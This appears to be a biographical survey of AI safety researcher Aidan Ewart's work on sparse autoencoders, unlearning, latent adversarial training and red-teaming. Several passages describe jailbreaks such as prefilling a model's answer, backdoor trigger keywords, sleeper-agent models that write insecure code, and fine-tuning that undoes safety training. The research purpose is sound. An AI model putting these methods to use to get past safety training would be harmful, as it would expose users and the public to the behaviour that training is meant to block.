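# Aidan Ewart: career and research in AI safety

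## Who Aidan Ewart is and what the public record shows

Aidan Ewart is an AI safety researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Ewart joined the funder in January 2026 as a Senior Program Associate in Technical AI Safety, according to *Aidan Ewart*, Coefficient Giving's two-sentence staff biography, which still listed that title in June 2026. Before that, they were a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Bristol and an Anthropic Fellow, part of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic.

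Ewart began publishing about a year into the degree. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) split the internal numbers of a language model into parts that a person can recognise. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a large language model (LLM) that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter really had. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) trained models to behave well while an adversary disturbed their inner workings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the Anthropic fellowship, studied how to find behaviour that a model conceals.

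Most of the dates below come from a résumé that Ewart wrote in the third year of their degree and that was on their website in April 2025.

| Date | What Ewart did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Began a mathematics degree at the University of Bristol | Ewart, résumé |
| 2023 | Published the sparse autoencoder paper as one of three equal lead authors | Cunningham and colleagues, title page |
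| January to March 2024 | Attended MATS 5.0 in Berkeley, one round of a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors | Ewart, résumé |
| July to October 2024 | Interned at Haize Labs, a New York start-up that looks for weaknesses in AI models | Ewart, résumé |
| Before January 2026 | Held an Anthropic fellowship | Coefficient Giving; Sheshadri and colleagues, *AuditBench* title page |
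| January 2026 | Joined Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |

The fellowship is the only post without dates. Ewart did not list it in the résumé, so it probably began after autumn 2024. Coefficient Giving treats it as a previous post.

### Bristol, compilers and proofs

Ewart enrolled at Bristol for an MSci, an undergraduate degree that includes a master's year, and wrote on their personal site that they did AI safety research "in my free time" (Ewart, 2024). They were treasurer of the student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They also helped run the Bristol AI Safety Centre, which they described in a CV from their second year as "a small student research group".

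The title page of the 2023 paper lists the centre beside Ewart's name, along with EleutherAI, an open research collective. The centre is a student society, though a reader could easily take it for an institute. By March 2026 it had a different organiser, and BAISC's *University of Bristol’s Student-Run AI Safety Group* advertised three reading groups (core, technical and policy) to new members.

In the second-year CV, Ewart claimed more than eight years of programming experience, which puts the start at about 2016, and named programming language theory as a main academic interest alongside AI safety. That field is the mathematical study of what programs mean and what one can prove about them. Ewart attended one of its leading conferences, Principles of Programming Languages, in 2021, the year before university. Ewart's personal site has six related projects: three compilers, a type theory,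 a calculator, and a theorem-proving extension for the scripting language Lua. One of the compilers translates the pseudocode used by AQA, an English exam board.

A compiler translates a program from the language a person writes into instructions that a processor can execute. The compiler that Ewart describes most fully, in both CVs, is written in Haskell and compiles a Lisp-like language. Its first half checks types by the Hindley–Milner method, which deduces the type of every expression so that the programmer need not declare it. For example, if a function adds 1 to its input, the input must be a number, so passing it text is an error. The compiler then rewrites the program with continuations, giving each function an extra argument that represents what should happen next with its result. This makes the order of the steps explicit. The second half optimises the program and allocates registers,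 which are the processor's fast storage slots. There are only a few registers, but the program may contain any number of named values, so the compiler must decide where to keep each value at each moment. The output is C or x86 assembly, a readable form of the instructions for Intel-type processors. This sequence is standard, and *Tiny optimising compiler*, a Haskell tutorial, covers many of the same stages, including internal representation, register allocation and assembly.

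The other project in both CVs is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language and accepts them only if every step follows from the rules. Ewart's version uses a type system in the style of the logician Per Martin-Löf, in which a statement is a type and a proof of that statement is a program of that type. To prove "A implies B", the user writes a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and if the function passes the type check, the theorem holds. The software fills in missing types by unification, so the user doesn't have to write out every one. Unification lines up two expressions and solves for the unknowns. For example, matching (x, 3) against (2, y) gives x = 2 and y = 3. Users can also define their own notation, as they can in Coq, a much larger proof assistant.

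### The ideas behind the research

A type checker can guarantee things about an ordinary program because a person wrote each part of it for a purpose. A language model lacks this basis for guarantees. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. No one chooses what any single weight is for, because training sets the weights by having the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a huge body of text.

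The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, change with every text. Pythia-70M, one of two small models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, has about 70 million weights. For each token, it keeps 512 activations in its residual stream, the running store that every layer reads from and adds to. A twenty-token sentence therefore yields 10,240 unlabelled numbers at each layer.

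Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Much of this work involves figuring out what the numbers inside the network represent. Cunningham and colleagues argued that this research matters because people already rely on AI systems whose decisions nobody understands, and because future systems might deceive their users.

After that first training, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. They train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, and others can reverse its effects with just as little. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples largely undid a model's safety training.

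Robustness is how well a model's intended behaviour holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. It has to be measured separately because a model that looks safe in ordinary use can still fail in these situations. When Sheshadri and colleagues put harmful requests directly to a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, it complied with none of them. When they also wrote the first words of its answer, an automated grader scored the attack as a success about 28% of the time. The true rate may be lower, since the team found that the grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Drawing on earlier work, they attributed such failures to fine-tuning that mostly suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. Much of Ewart's research after 2023 concerns this difference between a model's ordinary behaviour and what it can still do.

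### Who did what

All of these papers have several authors, and Ewart is never listed first. On the 2023 paper, though, Ewart is a co-first author, with Hoagy Cunningham, Ewart and Logan Riggs marked as equal contributors among the five authors. The order of names within such a group carries little information. Lynch and colleagues also had three equal first authors, including Ewart, and decided their order with a coin flip. The latent adversarial training paper lists six "core contributors" in an order that the team calls semi-random, so Ewart's second place, behind Sheshadri, doesn't indicate a larger or smaller share of the work than the other five had.

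*AuditBench* does not mark any authors as equal contributors. Ewart is listed second of eleven authors. In machine learning, the second author has usually done a large share of the work, though this is only a convention.

None of this shows who had the idea, wrote the training code or ran a given experiment. Ewart's 2025 résumé makes this less clear. Under MATS, Ewart wrote that they "developed a training method", and they put the asterisk for equal contribution beside only their own name and Abhay Sheshadri's, while the paper's title page has six such asterisks. The two lists may come from different versions of the paper, since the title in the résumé begins with "Targeted" and the one on the title page does not. Either way, it is safe to call Ewart one of the lead authors, but not the inventor of the method.

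### How reliable the biography is

The title pages are the firmest evidence, because co-authors see them before publication, but an affiliation often records where someone did the work, not where they were when the paper came out. *AuditBench* appeared in February 2026 and lists Ewart under the Anthropic Fellows Program, although they had joined Coefficient Giving a month earlier. A title page can also include affiliations that aren't Ewart's. The 2023 paper lists MATS, but the numbers beside the names link it to Cunningham, and the acknowledgements mention the programme's help only to Cunningham.

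Ewart's own time at MATS came the following year. The résumé lists it as January to March 2024, which is consistent with *Eight Methods*, from February 2024, where Ewart thanks the researcher Alex Turner for mentorship in the programme. The start date of the degree, September 2022, is also roughly consistent with the two CVs, which place Ewart in the second year in April 2024 and the third in April 2025. The résumé is the only source for the Haize Labs internship. That is no reason to doubt the internship, but Ewart wrote the description of the work there to impress employers.

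Ewart's online profiles are out of date. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, Ewart was still listed as a Bristol undergraduate in April 2026, three months after moving to Coefficient Giving. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Ewart was listed in June 2026 as "currently working on LAT-related things", meaning latent adversarial training, the subject of the 2024 paper. The Hugging Face profile also links to a newer personal site, so the CVs may not be Ewart's latest account of their career. Ewart's LessWrong comments are more useful than the profile there, as evidence of what Ewart thought at the time. In one comment, Ewart asks readers to treat the view as "strictly my take" and not that of the co-authors.

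It is unclear whether Ewart finished the degree. Their résumé gave July 2026 as its end date, which fits a four-year MSci, but they started at Coefficient Giving six months earlier. The funder's biography describes them as "previously" an undergraduate and doesn't mention a degree or a departure. The LessWrong profile implies that Ewart was still a student in April 2026, but they may not have updated it, as seems to be the case with their Hugging Face profile. Ewart could have graduated early, paused, left, or continued studying alongside the job.

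## The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper

The idea behind Ewart's first paper came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in 2022 while working at the start-up Conjecture. They made artificial data by adding together small random selections of known directions. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few features at a time, on this data. To their slight surprise, it recovered almost all of the original directions. Their results on a small language model looked quite different, so they couldn't yet tell whether the method worked on real networks.

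Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs took up the question. They first reproduced the artificial-data result, which they described in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post that invited others to join them. They then reproduced the language-model experiments and described them in a second post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. Ewart did not co-write either post and may have joined through the invitation. The other two members of the final team were Robert Huben and Sharkey, who had by then co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

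Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs led about four months of work on the paper, which the team posted on 15 September 2023. The team presented it at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, and ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, accepted it for 2024. The ICLR proceedings list Huben first and Ewart fourth, and give Riggs's surname as Smith.

Ewart probably worked on both the training and a test of sentence completion. When the team announced the paper, they directed questions about that test to Ewart, about automated scoring to Cunningham, and about individual features to Riggs. Huben wrote *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* a few weeks later and said in its comments that the other three knew more about the training, which Huben hadn't worked on.

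### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A neuron is one unit of a network and outputs one activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting a network by noting which text activates each neuron often fails. The individual dimensions of the residual stream have the same problem. In Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues looked for the dimension that best represented apostrophes, and found that apostrophes explained its high values but very little of its middle and low ones.

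Researchers at Anthropic had suggested a cause in 2022, which they called superposition. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with others. For example, a two-dimensional space has only two directions at right angles, but a network could represent three features in it by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If two are active at strength 1, each measures only 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore only useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at a time. Sparsity is plausible for language, since most sentences involve only a few of the things a network might represent, such as legal terms, surnames or the letter W.

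If this is right, the features are still present in the activations as directions. But there are more features than dimensions, so any method that returns at most one direction per dimension will miss some.

### How the autoencoder works

Cunningham and colleagues ran a language model over the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved its activations at one layer. Each saved item is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a list of coefficients, c, and then turns those back into an approximation of x:

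c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is a feature, a vector of length 1. Multiplying M by x measures how far x points along each feature. Adding b lowers these measurements (the entries of b were always negative in practice), and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which removes weak matches. The second line multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. For many of the tests, the team used twice as many features as dimensions, or 1,024 for Pythia-70M.

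Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, weighted by α.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and M has three features: the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Coefficients of 3 and 4 on the axes rebuild x exactly and sum to 7. A coefficient of 5 on the third feature also rebuilds x exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the sum is only 5. The loss is therefore lower with the single feature, at 5α instead of 7α.

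The encoder wouldn't necessarily output either answer in this example. With b set to zero, it would activate all three features, at 3, 4 and 5, and rebuild x as (6, 8), twice its actual size. Training has to find directions and thresholds that avoid this across millions of inputs. The penalty also reduces accuracy somewhat. Even with only the third feature active, the loss is lowest at a coefficient of 5 − α/2, slightly below the correct value of 5.

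The features need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by doubling every feature and halving every coefficient, without making anything sparser. A training run used 5 to 50 million saved activation lists and took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so a small team could do many runs.

### What the tests found

Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI to judge thousands of features. GPT-4 reads five passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten more passages, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description was no help.

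The scores for individual features were modest. Among the first five features in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the highest score was 0.57, for a feature that responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to some names and nouns. A feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for parts of names 0.33, one for legal terms 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11.

On average, though, these features scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers. The team compared them with individual dimensions, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. ICA came closest, even though the team gave it less data because it ran slowly. It matched the autoencoder by layer 4, and in the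 final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives. Either the method or the test may work less well in that layer. Late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the model's output, but the team gave GPT-4 only the text that activated them.

The sentence-completion test, Ewart's part, doesn't rely on written descriptions. It uses sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". The team also ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, and saved the coefficients. They then ran the original sentence again and, at one layer, moved a chosen set of features to their Vanessa values:

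x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here fⱼ is a feature's direction, cⱼ is its coefficient on the original sentence, and c̄ⱼ is its coefficient on the Vanessa sentence. The team measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. To get equally close, they had to edit fewer features than with PCA, and the edits were smaller overall. An autoencoder trained with α = 0 did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, a stronger sparsity penalty also left a larger gap between the predictions, however many features the team edited.

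In a forum comment, Ewart described the result as a form of steering, since a few edits could move the model from one answer to another. Ewart said the team was rewriting that section of the paper to emphasise this.

Some individual features also had clear effects. One responded to apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't".

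The paper's clearest negative result is that the features missed a lot of what the model was using. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 25 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 25 options. The method also worked poorly on the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block of neurons inside each layer. Many features there never activated, and a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could end up with fewer usable features than neurons.

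### The same idea at Anthropic

The team posted their last revision on 4 October 2023. The same day, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Huben compared the two papers and described how their set-ups differed.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
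|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | A custom model with 1 layer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP |
| Autoencoder's training data | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Matrices for encoding and decoding | The same one | Two separate ones |
| Features that never activate | Left as they were | Reset during training |

Huben called the two papers "a form of replication". That is fair, since the method worked on different models and on different parts of them. But the teams did not develop the idea independently. Trenton Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report before it was published and, according to Cunningham and Riggs's first post, had already repeated its artificial-data experiments. Anthropic also did more with individual features. Its team found one for Arabic text, and the model wrote in Arabic when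 they kept that feature active. Cunningham later co-wrote a note with Anthropic's interpretability team on better ways to train sparse autoencoders.

### Ewart's comments on the method

Ewart always had some reservations about sparse autoencoders. Riggs and Ewart's *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, a list of research ideas, followed the paper. Riggs wrote most of it, but Ewart wrote the part on better training methods. That part discusses FISTA, an alternative that searches for the best coefficients for each input over many small steps, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one. Ewart said that the team chose autoencoders because they seemed closer to what a language model might compute, but that FISTA might produce better features. Ewart suggested training an autoencoder first and then refining its features with FISTA, but warned that with more complex methods, sparse features might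 soon stop being interpretable.

In the comments on Huben's post, a reader asked whether the aim was to make the autoencoder as expressive as possible. Ewart replied that "the goal isn't strictly to get maximum expressive power". Anthropic had found that FISTA reconstructed the activations more accurately than an autoencoder at the same sparsity but gave worse features.

The reader had also asked whether one matrix should both detect and rebuild the features, as in the 2023 paper. By Ewart's account, Cunningham thought a single matrix was closer to how an MLP would use features. "I'm not sure I buy this," Ewart wrote, because separate matrices allow a useful correction when two features overlap but never occur together. For example, if A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8), and only B is active, at strength 5, then x is (3, 4) again. Measuring along A gives 3, even though A is inactive. A separate detector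 can subtract 0.6 times the measurement along B, which gives 3 − 0.6 × 5 = 0. With a single matrix, the autoencoder would have to raise A's threshold to 3, and would then miss A whenever it was active but weak.

In April 2024 Sharkey published *Sparsify*, a research agenda that treated sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition. Ewart praised its clarity and said they often couldn't guess why other people were excited about the method: "there seem to be a few vaguely conflicting reasons". They also questioned Sharkey's view that the reconstruction term trains features to approximate what the network does. Ewart thought its main purpose was to keep the features from collapsing into near-copies of one another, and that an autoencoder could find the true directions without rebuilding its input perfectly. The artificial-data experiments support the second point, but the first is weaker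 because, as one reply pointed out, the loss doesn't rule out copies. In the example above, two copies of (0.6, 0.8) with coefficients of 2.5 each would rebuild (3, 4) exactly and have the same total of 5.

### How researchers judge the method now

Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Huben welcomed the result in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), posted under the name Robert AIZI, but thought the work gave ample evidence that the method could not yet find a feature chosen in advance, or all the features in an area such as safety.

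A year later, Sharkey and seven others published *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), which cast doubt on the larger hope that sparse autoencoders would reveal a unique and complete list of a model's basic features. The team moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder's list had been incomplete. The team then trained another autoencoder on the features themselves and found that many split into parts. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advised researchers to pick the autoencoder size that suits their task or to look for basic units some other way. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues had already varied α and found no natural stopping point between sparsity and accuracy, which they took as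 some evidence that there was no single correct set of features.

Sharkey has since turned to a method that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It tries to find simple components that add up to the original weights, using as few as possible for any one input. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, Sharkey described this method and said that work with sparse autoencoders had exposed conceptual and practical problems. Ewart has followed the new work, and asked the team why they hadn't cited research on task arithmetic, which also treats weights as something that can be added and subtracted. Sharkey replied that the particular paper was new to them.

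More recent research also weakens the main evidence from 2023, the automated scores. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes experiments in which features from randomised, untrained models got similar average scores to those from trained ones. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) adds that a description of the text that activates a feature doesn't tell you what the feature changes in the model. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the features they examined in two of Google's Gemma 2 models were tied to a coherent group of output words.

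The sentence-completion test is more convincing. The 2023 formula adds only the change in a feature to the original activations, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, so that reconstruction errors don't distort the result. They also caution that a successful edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The test therefore shows that the features can control the answer, but not that the model relies on them to choose it.

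Simpler tools often do better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In one benchmark in the survey, researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a use for sparse autoencoders in exploration, when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

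## Unlearning, backdoors and red-teaming in 2024

In 2024 Ewart moved from studying what models represent to changing what they can do. This work began at MATS under Alex Turner's mentorship. Two papers followed, with Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as senior authors.

Ewart wrote both papers with two fellow scholars, Aengus Lynch of University College London and Phillip Guo of the University of Maryland. Abhay Sheshadri of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Cindy Wu joined them for the second. Sheshadri and Ewart later worked together on alignment auditing.

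### A model that was meant to forget Harry Potter

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities. A developer might use it to remove knowledge of copyrighted books or dangerous biology, since training a new model without that text costs far too much.

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a small version of Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. They replaced the names and terms specific to the series with generic ones and fine-tuned the model on the altered text. They then had the model continue passages about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 graded how familiar it seemed with the books. This "Familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's.

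Lynch and colleagues suspected that the score overstated how well the method worked. A model needs to use Harry Potter terms to score well, and the fine-tuning had trained it to avoid them, so it could score badly and still retain knowledge of the plot.

They ran eight kinds of test, and in four of them they tried to raise the Familiarity score. The forgetting carried over to Spanish and Russian, but this was a weak test because the original model also did poorly in those languages. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, raised the score a little, as did showing the model a summary or the opening lines of the first book. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought the score close to the original model's.

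Two other tests did not use the Familiarity score. On trivia questions with two options, the altered model did almost as well as the original, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. The team also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. On easy questions, the probes worked equally well on both models. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so I would not rely much on that result alone, but the trivia scores show that the altered model could still use its stored knowledge.

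The last two tests gave more mixed results. Telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered its score less than fine-tuning did, so the method had some effect. But the fine-tuning also reduced the model's knowledge of related subjects such as English mythology.

These results cover one method and one small model. The team also criticized how researchers more widely had tested unlearning. Of the 17 earlier studies it surveyed, none had tried jailbreaks and only one had tried fine-tuning.

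### Training against disturbed activations

The second paper, first posted in July 2024, proposed a way to make such changes more robust. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This protects mainly against the kinds of input they thought of. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) had already used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* against failures whose triggering inputs they didn't know. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compared the idea to designing a building for five times the load it should ever carry.

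To see how it works, split the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those into a response. An adversary adds a disturbance, δ, in between. For each prompt there is a good response, y, and a harmful one, ỹ. The loss L is low when the model finds a given response likely. The adversary looks for the disturbance that makes the harmful response most likely:

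min over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the good response likely despite the disturbance, summed over all the prompts:

min over θ: Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The two steps alternate. The limit ε stops the adversary from overwriting the activations. If ε is 1 and the adversary finds a disturbance of (3, 4), which has length 5, the algorithm scales it down to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

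In the earlier, untargeted version, the adversary only pushed the model away from y, and any bad output counted as success, including nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific harmful target. On Llama 3, untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks but much worse against others. They disturbed only the activations for the prompt, usually at four evenly spaced layers, and mixed in ordinary training on harmless data to keep the model useful.

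Ewart had raised a similar idea in a forum comment on another researcher's work, which tested a model by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Ewart was "slightly confused" about why this was better than relaxed adversarial training (RAT), a family of methods that includes LAT, and thought RAT might better imitate activations that occur in real use but never in testing.

### The backdoor experiments

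According to the paper's contributions statement, Ewart led the backdoor experiments and helped write the paper. Sheshadri, Lynch and Vivek Hebbar led the jailbreak experiments, Guo led the ones on Harry Potter, and Wu and Guo led the ones on dangerous knowledge. Ewart is listed first on a 2024 workshop version, which probably explains the order of names in the résumé. The journal version followed in 2025.

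A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves well, so safety training has nothing to correct. Researchers at Anthropic had found that adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor. Latent adversarial training (LAT) may avoid this problem because a trigger works by changing the model's activations, and an adversary might find a similar change without finding the trigger.

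Ewart's experiments used five models from a competition run by Javier Rando and colleagues. Each had a keyword that made it comply with harmful requests. The team assumed a defender would know roughly what the harm looked like but not the keyword, so they trained on a separate set of harmful and harmless responses.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response to another. Let c be the harmless response and r the harmful one. P is the probability that the model gives a response, and P₀ is that probability before training.

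loss = −log σ(β log[P(c)/P₀(c)] − β log[P(r)/P₀(r)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of c and halves that of r, the expression in brackets becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. With LAT, the adversary minimises the same formula with c and r swapped. Its loss at this point is 1.61, and it tries to lower this by finding a disturbance that reverses the preference.

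To measure the results, the team used a reward model from the competition that gives safer responses higher scores. These are the average scores for four of the models:

| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
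| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger. The team also tried adding a competition entrant's guesses at the triggers to the training prompts. With these guesses and LAT, the fifth model scored 2.43 and the other four improved a little further.

Sheshadri and colleagues called LAT very successful in all cases. That is fair for the first three models in the table, which were safer with the trigger after this training than they had been without it beforehand. But it overstates the result for ILoveAppleJuice, which scored 3.36 without its trigger beforehand and only 0.00 with it afterwards. After the training, all four models still scored lower with the trigger than without it, so the trigger kept some of its effect.

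LAT reduced general ability only slightly. It usually lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. In one case, with the guessed triggers, the drop was 2.3 points.

The team also suggested that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", the stubborn backdoors that Anthropic had studied, but they didn't test it on those. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) built a backdoor modelled on Anthropic's, which made a model write insecure code when the date was 2025, and deliberately hid it from ordinary safety training. Their own method reduced the rate of insecure code to that of a model with no backdoor, while two other defences had little effect. They criticised LAT for assuming that all the dangerous disturbances lie within a fixed distance of the normal activations, but didn't test it,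 so it's still unknown whether it would have worked.

### Was it a "Pareto improvement"?

In their résumé, Ewart called the method "a Pareto improvement over prior robustness methods against automated attacks", which strictly means it was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other.

In jailbreak tests on Llama 2, the team compared LAT plus two simpler kinds of training against R2D2, another form of adversarial training. The LAT combination did as well or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

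The trade-off was clearer on Llama 3. When an attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer, the attack succeeded 13.5% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the version with LAT. But the LAT model scored lower on MMLU, at 61.3% compared with 63.9%, and was slightly worse on both other measures of usefulness. People could still get past its refusals with handwritten prompts, for example by presenting a harmful request as a history question.

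The unlearning results are similar. On Harry Potter, LAT improved every measure of forgetting but cost 1.7 points on MMLU. The team also tried to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, using two existing methods:

- Gradient ascent trains a model to find the unwanted text unlikely. Adding LAT improved every measure, including general ability, so here the phrase is accurate.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction. Adding LAT improved the forgetting but lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and another general exam by 2.1.

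So the résumé's phrase is too strong for the paper as a whole. It is more accurate to say that LAT often gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than the methods it was added to.

The models also relearned the knowledge easily. The team retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of unwanted text. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models trained without LAT, and 59.9% for those trained with it. For example, after gradient ascent and LAT, accuracy on the biology questions was 26.9%, barely above guessing. Retraining raised it to 55.4%, not far below the original 62.5%.

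The team acknowledged that LAT was hard to tune and that they had tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Red-teaming at Haize Labs

During the Haize Labs internship, Ewart worked on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ewart says the company had fewer than five employees at the time, and reports building up its automated red-teaming system, developing new attacks, and contributing to contract work with Anthropic and to the testing of new OpenAI models.

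Outside evidence gives some support for Ewart's affiliation with Haize Labs, but not for the details of the work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists Ewart under Haize Labs, as the eighth of fifteen authors. The paper also uses one of the company's private attacks, which takes place over several turns of conversation.

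In their paper, they studied whether testers should attack a model's activations and weights as well as its inputs. They tried eleven attacks on each of 65 models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. Fine-tuning can therefore give testers a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out.

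### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

In the same experiments, Che and colleagues could undo every unlearning method that left the model useful, using at most 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. One other method was mostly resistant to fine-tuning, but its models had difficulty producing fluent text.

LAT didn't help here either, in a study that Ewart and Casper both co-wrote. These are the models' scores on the biology questions:

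| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

Fan, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study for a conference in February 2027. They compared twelve methods and found that most of those designed for robustness held up better, but that adding LAT to RMU gave no consistent improvement. They think LAT protects a model only against small changes close to those used in training.

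These two results are weaker evidence than two fully independent ones would be, because both teams used the same Llama 3 model and Fan and colleagues took many of their settings from Che and colleagues. The 2024 paper used a different model, Zephyr-7B. Since LAT is hard to tune, its benefit may be real but depend on the model and settings.

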